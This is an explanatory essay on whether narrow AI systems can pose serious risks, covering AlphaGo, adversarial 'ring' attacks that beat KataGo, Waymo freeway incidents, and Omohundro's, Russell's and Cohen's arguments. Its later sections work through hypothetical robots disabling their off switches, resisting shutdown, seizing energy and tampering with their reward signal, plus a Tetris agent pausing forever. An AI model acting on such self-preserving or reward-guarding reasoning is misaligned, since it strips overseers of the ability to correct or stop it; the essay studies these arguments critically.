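# Whether Narrow AI Systems Confined to Limited Domains Can Pose Serious Risks

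## What a narrow AI system is and what counts as a serious risk

A narrow AI system performs well at one kind of task and cannot do others. Examples include chess programs, software that reads X-rays, and software that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. A general AI system can do many unrelated kinds of task. The leading language models of 2026 are general, since the same trained model can write software, draft a contract and prove a theorem. Most writing about AI as a danger to humanity is about general systems, usually ones at or above human ability. But Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, notes that some authors think extreme but narrow capabilities could be enough to endanger humanity.

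Whether narrow AI systems can pose serious risks depends a good deal on what "narrow" and "serious" mean. A game-playing program is a convenient first example because its makers have published in detail how it works.

### AlphaGo

AlphaGo is a program that the AI company Google DeepMind built to play Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. In March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one.

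*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion a few months earlier. It takes the board position as a 19 × 19 image and processes it with neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose internal numbers, or weights, are adjusted by training. A policy network gives a probability for every legal move, and a value network forecasts the winner with a single number.

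The program combines the two in a search that grows a tree of possible continuations. The search favours moves that have scored well so far, with a bonus for moves that the policy network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. At the edge of the tree, the program scores the position twice, once with the value network and once by quickly playing the game out to the end, and averages the scores. After many runs, it plays the move that the search has visited most often.

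DeepMind set the weights in three rounds of training. It first trained a policy network on about 30 million positions from an internet Go server, until the network predicted the human player's move 57% of the time. Then the network played against earlier versions of itself, and each result shifted the weights towards moves that had led to wins. DeepMind trained the value network last, on another 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game.

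An objective is the quantity that a system is designed or trained to maximise. AlphaGo's objective was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and zero for every move before the end, regardless of the margin of victory. If *p* is the chance of winning, the expected score is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. The programmers had AlphaGo resign when its best available move scored below −0.8, meaning a chance of winning below 10%. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016) reports that in the fourth game, which Lee won, AlphaGo fell behind and played some strange moves that lost further points before it resigned. Those moves are consistent with an objective that treats a one-point loss the same as a thirty-point loss.

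An action space is the complete set of actions open to a system. In Go, a player can place a stone on one of up to 361 points or pass, and AlphaGo could also resign. AlphaGo could select a move but not physically place a stone, so Aja Huang, a DeepMind programmer, sat across from Lee and relayed moves between the program and the board. The photograph with Chouard's *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* (2016) shows Huang in that seat.

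A system's domain is the set of situations it is built or trained to handle. AlphaGo's domain is positions on a Go board. It could not take a chess position as input, so it would be a little misleading to say that it was bad at chess.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, judged positions using rules that its programmers wrote by hand with help from grandmasters. It made up for the crudeness of those rules by examining an enormous number of positions, thousands of times more than AlphaGo examined in its match with the European champion. Bundy (2017) points out in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* that neither system could do anything except play its game, and that both needed a person to move the pieces. So learning from data, as AlphaGo did, does not by itself make a system any broader than one that follows handwritten rules.

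### The method and the trained system

People sometimes cite AlphaZero as a counterexample because it plays Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, did use one training method for all three games. AlphaZero started from random play, given only the rules. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, a champion program, after four hours of training, and then lost none of their 100 games.

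But "AlphaZero" in that sentence refers to a training method. Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance for each game, each with its own weights, inputs and outputs. The Go player chooses among 362 moves, the chess player among 4,672 and the shogi player among 11,259. Plaat (2026) writes in *Learning to Play* that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, and that training starts from scratch for every game.

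The method's success in several games is not evidence that a system trained to play Go could do anything else. But anyone who has the method can use it to make a new narrow system for a new purpose, perhaps quickly. The four hours of chess training were expensive, though, because they took about 5,000 specialised chips. Still, a method that produces a harmless product can also produce harmful ones.

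Skill and breadth are separate measurements. A widely used scale by Morris and colleagues rates systems on both, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) uses it to class AlphaGo as "Virtuoso Narrow AI", meaning it matches the top 1% of skilled adults. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) rates AlphaGo one level higher, as superhuman at Go and "not competent at anything else". *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) uses a version of the scale that rates AlphaGo and Deep Blue as virtuoso and AlphaZero as superhuman. The three papers disagree about AlphaGo's skill level, but all classify it as narrow.

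### Narrow by competence and narrow by permission

AlphaGo is narrow by competence because it lacks the skill or knowledge to do anything but play Go. A system can also be narrow only by permission, meaning that it is capable of more but has just one task and limited access. For example, a leading language model would look narrow to passengers if a railway company set it up to answer questions about tickets, with access only to the timetable.

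The ticket assistant's limits are easier to get around than AlphaGo's. To get AlphaGo to write a computer virus, someone would have to build and train a different system. A user might get the ticket assistant to try just by finding the right wording, or an engineer might do so by changing a setting. AlphaGo's limits are part of the program, so one can check them by examining it, while the assistant's depend mostly on the software around it and the people who run it. The fact that the assistant only sells tickets is therefore much less reassuring than the fact that AlphaGo only plays Go.

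The line between narrow and general AI is not always clear. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which sorts AI systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence, defines narrow AI as AI trained for a specific task "or family of tasks", and a family can include many tasks. A program that designs proteins does one kind of task, but people can use its designs for many different purposes.

The strongest AI systems of late 2026 are general. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind document, describes a clear trend from systems built for single tasks, of which Deep Blue is perhaps the best example, towards general-purpose ones. But narrow systems are still in use, some of them in places where mistakes matter.

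Breast cancer screening in Sweden is one such place. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, where two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI support. The software assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them spot suspicious areas. Screening with the software caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and both groups had 98.5% of healthy women correctly cleared. At an earlier stage of the trial, the software had cut the radiologists' reading by 44%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

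The trial's main measure, however, was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without, a difference of about eleven women between groups of roughly 53,000, which chance could easily explain. The researchers had set out to show only that AI support was not more than 20% worse. Their uncertainty range extended to 18% worse, so the software narrowly passed.

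This system could hurt somebody by sending a scan to only one radiologist, who misses a tumour that a second would have caught. It is much harder to see how it could cause harm on a larger scale.

### How much harm is serious

Researchers who study extreme risks usually grade a harm by how many people it reaches and by whether they can recover from it. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, trace a grid of this sort to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, with the number of people affected along one side and the severity for each of them along the other. Four levels are enough for the present question:

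- Harm to individuals: a missed tumour, a fatal car crash, a person wrongly refused a loan. There may be many victims, but the harm comes to them one at a time.
- Large regional disaster: a single event, or a connected run of them, that kills or ruins people across a city or a country. The gas leak at Bhopal in 1984 is an example from outside AI.
- Global catastrophe: a disaster that kills or gravely harms people across much of the world, as the influenza pandemic of 1918 did.
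- Existential risk: a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. A collapse from which civilisation never recovers would count even if millions of people survived it.

An existential catastrophe is by definition one from which the world cannot recover. The 1918 pandemic killed a great many people, but the world recovered. Showing that a system could cause deaths on a large scale is therefore not enough to show that it poses an existential risk.

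All four levels are serious in the ordinary sense of the word, and a hospital buying screening software should care most about the lowest. Problems arise when people use evidence about one level in an argument about another. A single documented injury shows that a system can hurt someone, and a trial like the Swedish one can even show how often it does. No such record exists for whether a system can threaten humanity, because nobody would be left who could compile one. That case has to be made through a chain of steps: what the system can do, who would have given it the means, why nobody would stop it in time, and why the survivors could not rebuild. Each step needs its own support. Kasirzadeh adds that attempts to estimate the probability of the whole chain rely on subjective judgement, because data on unprecedented events are so scarce.

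Accidents with self-driving cars would not add up to a threat to humanity, however many there were. Bundy makes roughly this argument when he says that narrow machines endanger individual people but not humankind. Decades without a catastrophe also prove little about systems that nobody has yet connected to anything dangerous.

AI may also contribute to serious risks indirectly. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen use the philosopher Toby Ord's term "risk factor" for something that may not itself be able to destroy humanity's future but makes such an outcome more likely, or makes people less able to respond. Their example is a war between great powers, which might push the countries involved towards nuclear or biological weapons. They argue that existing AI is already a risk factor because it affects the balance of power and the information people rely on. Kasirzadeh describes a similar route, in which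 many smaller disruptions weaken institutions until an ordinary shock causes an irreversible collapse.

These arguments deserve attention, partly because they don't require a superhuman machine. They also set a low bar for what counts as a risk factor. Electricity and the combustion engine have presumably made some catastrophes more likely and others less likely, but few people would call either an existential threat for that reason. Calling a narrow system a risk factor is informative only with some idea of how much it raises the risk and whether its benefits outweigh that increase. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe possible pathways but explicitly don't attempt that assessment.

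### Four senses of "confined"

People often argue that narrow systems are safe because they are confined to a limited domain. "Confined" can mean at least four different things. AlphaGo is confined fairly well in all four senses, so it is a poor guide to systems that are confined in only one or two.

- Skill. AlphaGo can play Go and nothing else. Does a lack of other skills keep a system harmless, or can one skill do great damage if it is the wrong one?
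- Goals. AlphaGo's objective refers only to the result of a game. Could a system with an objective that small still have reason to interfere with the world outside, for example to prevent people from switching it off?
- Actions. AlphaGo could name a point on a board, and Huang did the rest. What changes when the output goes straight to a brake, a stock exchange or a missile battery, with no Huang in between?
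- Supplies. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips, all of which needed electricity, cooling and people to look after them. Does such dependence mean that people can always stop a system, or does it also mean that a great many systems can fail at the same moment?

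## The environments people build so that narrow systems can work

A narrow system does its task well only under certain conditions, which people have usually arranged for it. An environment arranged so that a limited machine can work in it is a built niche. For example, AlphaGo's opponents took turns, placed one stone at a time and stopped when the game was over. The idea matters for safety because a machine that needs a built niche to work well isn't necessarily confined to it.

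The philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman developed the idea of "niche space" in papers up to 1995 and summarized it in *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?* (1996). Design space contains every possible design for a behaving system, and niche space contains every possible niche, which here means a set of requirements and constraints rather than a place. A design seldom simply passes or fails in a niche, because one that gains speed may lose accuracy or adaptability. Success in one niche is also weak evidence of success in others. Sloman's example is that a machine able to pass for human in conversation might still be unable to learn to fly an airliner safely.

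A design doesn't need to be clever to fit its niche. Sloman describes purely reactive systems, which respond to triggers without first comparing possible actions, and suggests that insects may work this way. If such a system matches its niche well, its inflexibility does no harm. An engineer with a limited machine can therefore either improve the machine or make the requirements easier.

### Floridi's dishwasher

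The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls the second option "enveloping". In robotics, an envelope is the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach. Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, recounts Floridi's main example, the dishwasher. A humanoid robot at the kitchen sink would constantly face new situations. It might scrub a nonstick pan with an abrasive brush, or mistake a tablet computer for a plate. A dishwasher avoids these problems because engineers built a closed box in which spraying everything with hot water is the right thing to do. The person loading it still does the hard part, which is deciding what belongs in the box.

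Floridi (2013), in *Enveloping the World How Reality Is Becoming AI Friendly*, applies the idea to the world at large, which he thinks is becoming friendlier to AI. On this view, driverless vehicles get around more easily because their surroundings suit them better, not because anyone has built real intelligence. On the fully enveloped road that Robbins describes, signs and lane markings would send signals to the cars, all the cars would be driverless and unable to leave the road, and pedestrians and cyclists would have to stay away.

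Floridi worries that people will end up adapting to the machines without choosing to. Robbins adds that people who can't afford a driverless car might have to put up with crumbling roads while money goes into infrastructure for those who can.

### Robbins's five things to know

Floridi uses enveloping to explain when machines succeed. Robbins uses it to decide when they are acceptable. He thinks people can responsibly use a machine whose internal reasoning nobody understands, as long as they know five things about it:

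- Training data: the examples it learned from. Programs that detect skin cancer learned mostly from pictures of fair-skinned patients, and they do badly on darker skin.
- Inputs: what it takes in, with all its sensors combined. A mole classifier takes one picture of a mole, while a driverless car combines many sensors in endless ways.
- Functions: what it is for. Without a definite function, nobody can test whether the machine is any good.
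- Outputs: everything it can do. A driverless car's function is to get from one place to another, but its outputs include every turn, swerve and stop.
- Boundaries: the situations it can meet. A robot vacuum cleaner has one floor of a home, which its owner can inspect. A robot that guided blind people outdoors could meet almost anything.

A strict limit on one of these can make up for a looser one on another. If nobody can predict a machine's inputs, all its possible outputs have to be harmless. Robbins points out that AlphaGo would still produce only legal Go moves if it were fed live security-camera footage from all over the world. A machine that fires bullets might also be acceptable if it fires only on a person's command and sits in a bulletproof room.

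His most useful example is a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. If it raises a false alarm, an ambulance may make a wasted trip. If it misses a real case, the caller is no worse off than without the program, but only if the people answering the phones haven't come to rely on it.

Robbins accepts that general AI could not meet his conditions, since nobody could list its inputs and outputs. He also concludes that using a narrow system is unethical if its envelope is too hard to build, and he gives driverless cars as his example.

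### The argument from niches to safety

These ideas suggest an argument that narrow systems are safe. A narrow system works only in a niche that people build and maintain, so people can contain the system by keeping the niche small or taking it away.

Computer scientist Michael Littman made a related argument in Scientific American's *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse*, in the week AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. He expects machines to replace people in any well-defined task, because a specialised device has nothing the task doesn't need. A hoe digs up roots better than a hand does, but it can't hold a spear. People, however, keep changing the rules, the measures of success and even the purpose of what they do. Winning a closed contest is therefore weak evidence that a machine can handle open-ended problems, where part of the work is deciding what counts as winning.

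Littman was asking how people can remain valuable, not whether machines are dangerous, but his argument supports the claim that the strength of a system like AlphaGo depends on its niche and won't transfer elsewhere. The argument also gives people a strong reason to build more niches. If a specialised machine outperforms people whenever someone can state the goal precisely, businesses will look for ways to state more goals precisely. Each machine may stay as narrow as before while such machines act in more and more places.

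### Surprises inside the niche

It is easy to confuse the claim that a narrow system works only in its niche with the claim that it always works there. Go is a good test of the second claim because it is about as closed as a niche can be. The rules fix every legal move, and outside conditions such as weather don't affect the game.

KataGo is a freely available Go program that learned by playing against itself, much as AlphaZero did, and it is far stronger than any human player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attacker programs to beat it. These programs could only place stones or pass, like any player. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. They trained each attacker in games against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions and moving to stronger ones as the attacker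 began to win. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. It steered the game into positions where KataGo passed too early, then passed as well, which ended the game with the attacker ahead on points. The researchers then blocked KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

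So researchers trained a second attacker against the patched program, which draws KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. A Go program's search is measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best humans, the unpatched version lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. With ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. For most of a typical losing game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

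The attacker is weak enough at Go that human amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring trick from the attacker's game records and won over 90% of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using ring positions as the starting point for a small share of its practice games. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against an updated version. But after more training, the attacker won 47% of 400 games against that version, even when KataGo searched 4,096 visits per move.

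*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own continuing practice on ring positions. The second was nine rounds of training the defender against the latest attacker and then training the attacker again. The third was a new Go program built around a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. KataGo's network combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, and its developer had suspected that this made it misjudge large rings.

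| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 version) | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 version) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions (May 2024 version) | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, final attacker of the race | 65,536 | 42% |
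| Nine-round arms race | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from taking one back. Most of the other successful attacks were new versions of the ring attack. The transformer's failure suggests that the type of network is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges.

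The defences did help. Extra search sometimes made an attack nearly useless, as the 4% in the table shows, and protecting a program against one fixed attack took few resources. Finding an attack also took a lot of effort. The ring attacker needed about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training, and KataGo's many human users had apparently never found the trick. Wang and colleagues add that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

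Even so, these results expose a gap in Robbins's five conditions. Somebody could know all five things about KataGo and still not know that rings of stones would beat it. The gap matters little for a dishwasher, because nobody gains by exploiting its weaknesses, and the worst outcome for KataGo was a lost game. But Robbins also counts spam filters and fraud detectors among the successfully enveloped systems, and plenty of people would profit from finding similar weaknesses in them.

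### When the niche is a public road

A dishwasher's manufacturer builds the machine's whole working environment and sells it with the machine, but driverless taxis work in an environment that mostly belongs to other people. Waymo's cars run without a human driver only in mapped areas and under certain conditions, and they share the streets there with everyone else.

Their safety record on those streets is very good. Waymo counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Over that distance, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than expected for human drivers, roughly 180 instead of 1,020. They were in 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, about three instead of about 58. These figures include crashes that were not the Waymo car's fault. The company adjusts the human injury rate for crashes that drivers never report to the police, and its human comparisons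 for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that insurers fund. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, almost the same as the company's own figure, and 68% fewer crashes serious enough for a police report. The reduction in police-reported crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the cars did slightly worse than people, though on little data. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, notes that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Low speeds probably partly explain why Waymo's crashes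 were less severe.

This record is hard to reconcile with Robbins's verdict on driverless cars. The cars injured far fewer people than human drivers would have, even though the streets stayed open to pedestrians and the signs had no transmitters. Better sensors and software achieved much of what Floridi expected to require changes to the surroundings. Robbins had anticipated the appeal to lives saved, and replied that no such calculation makes it less disturbing that a car may hit someone for reasons nobody knows, but one can share that unease and still prefer fewer injuries.

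But he was right that an open environment keeps producing new situations. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, who got out of a Waymo while it was moving at 35 miles per hour. The car braked hard, ran over the teenager's foot at four miles per hour and came to rest on it. Stopping and staying put is usually the safest thing a car can do, but here it kept the foot pinned for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted the car off. The foot was not broken.

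Freeways caused more persistent trouble, even though they seem easier than city streets because they have no crossings and hardly any pedestrians. Waymo began offering passengers freeway rides in California in November 2025. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that incidents in May 2026 led to restrictions, corrective work and a nationwide pause, and that freeway rides gradually resumed from late July. On November 5, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

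On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere, though it kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The company said there were no injuries or collisions.

The crash record could not have given much warning of this, because its human benchmark leaves out freeways. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that even the existing figures are hard to interpret because Waymo's cars and software keep changing.

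The safety argument depends on people maintaining the freeway, and they do. But the road crews and police officers who maintain it place barriers and patrol cars with human drivers in mind, and they can change the environment overnight. Other parts of it can fail without anyone choosing to change them, as when a power cut strands driverless cars.

This episode supports the argument's conclusion, that people can contain the system, fairly well. Six days after the Burlingame incident, a regulator restricted where the cars could operate, and the company restricted them further than it had to. But conditions were favourable, because there was only one operator, it needed a permit, and a car in the wrong lane is easy to see. This was also the second attempt to contain the cars, since the corrections after May had not kept them out of construction zones. The ban left the city service running, which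 gives more than half a million rides a week, and shutting that down would be a much bigger step. If cities ever rebuilt their roads for driverless cars, as Floridi imagined, removing the cars could mean rebuilding the roads again.

### Competence and consequences

A dishwasher's box makes washing up simple enough for a crude machine and keeps the hot water off the kitchen floor. The rules of Go likewise made the game manageable for AlphaGo and limited its output to moves. In both cases, the environment that allows the system to work also contains its effects, but other environments may not always do both.

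Maps and lane markings make driving easier for a self-driving car, but they don't stop it from hitting someone. They help the car drive competently only in a limited range of situations. Outside that range, the car may no longer know how to drive safely, but it can still act. AlphaGo could do nothing with a chess position, whereas a car that has driven into a construction site may still be moving and is heavy enough to injure people.

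A machine can also cause harm outside its niche while working perfectly inside it. Robbins concedes that his five conditions don't settle which jobs a machine should have, and that people could know everything the conditions require about a system whose task was to create a superbug. Such a system might never act outside its niche, and its skill might be useless anywhere else, but that wouldn't protect anyone once somebody had made the germ and carried it out of the laboratory.

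## Whether a chess program could have reason to resist being unplugged

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that an objective can be dangerous even if it refers only to the result of a game, as AlphaGo's does. He begins with a chess-playing robot. Unless its builders take special precautions, he argues, it will resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, even if nobody programs it to do these things.

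### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions in the world most likely to accomplish it. It doesn't matter what the goal is or how the system works inside. The part about shutdown then comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. The robot's objective is to win as many games of chess as possible, and nothing else counts.
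2. The robot can predict that it will win no games while it is off.
3. Some of the actions open to the robot affect whether it stays on.
4. The robot takes whichever action leads to the most expected wins.
5. So if protecting its power supply leads to more expected wins than leaving it alone, the robot protects its power supply.

The robot in this argument tries to stay on only because that helps it achieve another goal, not because it fears death. A goal pursued for this reason is called an instrumental goal.

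In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), the same reasoning gives the robot reason to break into computers for more computing power and to rob banks for money to spend on chess books and tutors. It also has reason to make copies of itself in case someone destroys one. It would resist an engineer who tried to make it play checkers, because it would then play less chess. If the engineer kept trying to unplug it, it would have reason to kill him, since nothing in its objective counts against murder.

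The robot needs electricity to stay on, and more electricity could run more computers, which might help it win more games. Omohundro's talk lists "free energy", meaning energy available to do work, among the resources needed for almost any goal, along with space, time and matter.

Premise 4 is the least obvious, because few real machines calculate anything like their expected wins over a lifetime. Omohundro defends it with a theorem from economics. If a system's choices don't amount to maximising some expected score, there are situations where it loses resources and gets nothing back. His example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles. A system that could examine and rewrite its own code would have reason to remove such inconsistencies, and would get steadily closer to being a pure maximiser.

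The argument assumes abilities far beyond those of a chess program. A robot that can model people, rewrite its own code and rob a bank is a general AI system by any reasonable definition, and only its objective is narrow. If the argument works, it shows that a narrow objective doesn't make a capable system safe, but not that a narrow AI system would resist shutdown.

Omohundro also qualifies the argument by saying that a system will act on these tendencies, which he calls "drives", unless something explicitly contradicts them. His remedy is to include other people's interests in the objective and to back that up with laws. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) advises a player who can't play while switched off to try to stay on. But a particular machine may not be built to follow that advice, even if doing so would serve its goal.

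### A worked example

Suppose the robot expects to play 100 games and win 90% of them, and there is a 10% chance that someone will unplug it halfway through. If it leaves the switch alone, it has a 90% chance of playing every game, for 90 expected wins, and a 10% chance of stopping with 45:

0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 45 = 85.5

If the robot can disable the switch in the time it takes to play one game, it is then certain to play 99 games, and its expected number of wins is 0.9 × 99 = 89.1. That is 3.6 more than if it left the switch alone, so a robot that fits all four premises will disable it.

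More generally, let *N* be the number of games, *w* the share the robot wins, *q* the chance that someone unplugs it, *f* the fraction of games it misses if they do, and *c* the number of games it gives up to disable the switch. The robot can expect *wN*(1 − *qf*) wins if it leaves the switch alone and *w*(*N* − *c*) if it disables it, so disabling the switch gives more expected wins whenever *c* is less than *qfN*. Here *qfN* is five games and *c* is one.

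The win rate *w* cancels out. A robot that won only 10% of its games would make the same choice as a champion, so getting better at chess doesn't make this robot any more likely to disable its switch. The decision depends on how likely and how costly the interruption is, and on how cheaply the robot can prevent it. A few small changes reverse it:

| Version of the robot | Expected score if it leaves the switch alone | Expected score if it disables the switch | Better choice |
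|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.5 | 89.1 | Disable |
| Chance of unplugging is only 1% | 89.55 | 89.1 | Leave alone |
| No action affects the switch | 85.5 | Not possible | Leave alone |
| Only the current game counts | 0.9 | 0 | Leave alone |
| Touching the switch costs a penalty of five wins | 85.5 | 84.1 | Leave alone |

Removing the action is the most robust of these changes. The robot would still win more games if nobody unplugged it, but it would have no way to stop anyone from unplugging it. AlphaGo had the same limit, since it could only choose a point on the board, pass or resign.

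If the robot is rewarded only for the current game, as AlphaGo was in training, games 51 to 100 are worth nothing to it, so it has no reason to give up the current game to protect them. This fix is incomplete, because a small incentive to disable the switch would return if someone might pull the plug mid-game and disabling the switch took no time. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of interruption, the robot's expected wins would be 0.8991 with the switch working and 0.9 with it disabled.

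The penalty is the weakest fix, because it has to exceed what the robot would gain by disabling the switch. If the robot expected to play 1,000 games instead of 100, disabling the switch would gain it 44.1 wins, and a penalty of five would no longer stop it.

### The coffee robot

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives a well-known variant in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016). A robot's only task is to fetch coffee. It can't do that if it is switched off, so it has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere.

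The coffee robot is in one way harder to fix than the chess robot, because fetching a coffee is already a single short task, with no long future to remove from the objective. If there is a 10% chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way, and disabling the switch takes a few seconds, doing so raises the chance of success from about 90% to nearly 100%. The robot also needs arms and freedom of movement to do its job, so the switch may well be within reach.

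Russell's remedy is to change the robot's objective to giving people what they value, and to have it start out uncertain about what that is. Such a robot can benefit from a working off switch. Suppose it has a plan that is 80% likely to do some good, worth +1, and 20% likely to do harm, worth −2. Going ahead regardless has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Leaving the switch to a person who will press it only if the plan is harmful raises the expected value to 0.8, because the person blocks the bad outcome.

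The benefit disappears if the robot becomes certain that its plan is good, and it becomes a disadvantage if the person tends to press the switch at the wrong moments. The remedy also requires a machine that can form some idea of what people value, which a chess program can't do. For a narrow AI system, it is much simpler to leave the switch out of the actions it can take.

### Energy without limit

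Omohundro also said in his talk that a chess robot could go wrong if its objective is the number in an internal register that counts its wins, because it can raise the number without playing. He thought designers could avoid this by stating the objective in terms of what should happen in the world.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that this solution fails for an advanced agent that has to work out its goal from the rewards it receives. Cohen and Hutter explain why in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation. In their example, a box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera shows the number to the agent, which picks actions to make it as high as possible. The agent's past rewards have always matched both the number on the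 box and the number the camera saw, so either could be what it is supposed to maximise. It can find out by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, so the agent then tries to control what the camera sees.

Holding up a piece of paper is harmless, but making sure that the camera keeps seeing a 1 forever is dangerous. An asteroid might hit the camera, or people might interfere, and the agent could always use more energy to make such events slightly less likely. People would therefore be competing with it for all the energy on Earth. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, they would have no energy left to grow food.

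The agent with the camera seeks energy mainly to guard its reward, and it never has enough. The chess robot gains 3.6 wins by disabling a switch and can then go back to chess. The camera agent gains something by cutting a one-in-a-million risk to one in two million, and then by halving it again. These gains soon become tiny, but the agent keeps seeking energy because nothing else in its objective competes for it.

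The conclusion holds only if the agent can gain that much power and agents this advanced would beat people in a direct contest. The agent must also be curious enough to run the experiment with the paper and have no strong built-in belief that the box is what matters. These are large assumptions, but Cohen and Hutter find them plausible for sufficiently advanced agents. A chess program does not meet the first one, because it cannot put anything in front of a camera.

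Cohen and colleagues discuss, with reservations, a proposed remedy called myopia, which means making an agent care only about the near future. The "only the current game counts" row of the table is a special case of this. Cohen and Hutter also suggest a possible ban on agents that use extensive computation to plan over the long term in environments that include humans. Such a ban would presumably not cover chess programs.

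All of these arguments are about motive, and whether people could in practice cut the power is a separate matter.

### Objections to the premises

Jan Broersen of Utrecht University rejected premise 3 for chess programs in 2018. He argues in Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* that a program's goal has no meaning outside the search space in which its designers defined it, which for a chess program is the game of chess. More computing power lets the program examine more chess positions, but it doesn't make the program consider power sockets. Broersen also doubts premise 1, because he thinks the goals belong to the designers and not to the program, but he does not press this objection.

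He then considers a program that can search over actions beyond the game, and concedes that it could find the tactics Omohundro describes. He says people who teach chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants shouldn't be surprised when it kills its opponent. But he thinks bringing in such a system begs the question.

Broersen is right about ordinary game programs. KataGo kept losing to the same trick with rings of stones, and its only response was to place more stones. But Broersen concedes most of what Omohundro claimed, because Omohundro's robot acts in the world by definition. The remaining dispute is over how often people will give a system more possible actions than its task requires.

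Designers can accidentally make a program's search space broader than they intended by including actions without noticing. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), mention a program that learned to pause a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. Pausing isn't really a move in Tetris, but it was in the program's action space.

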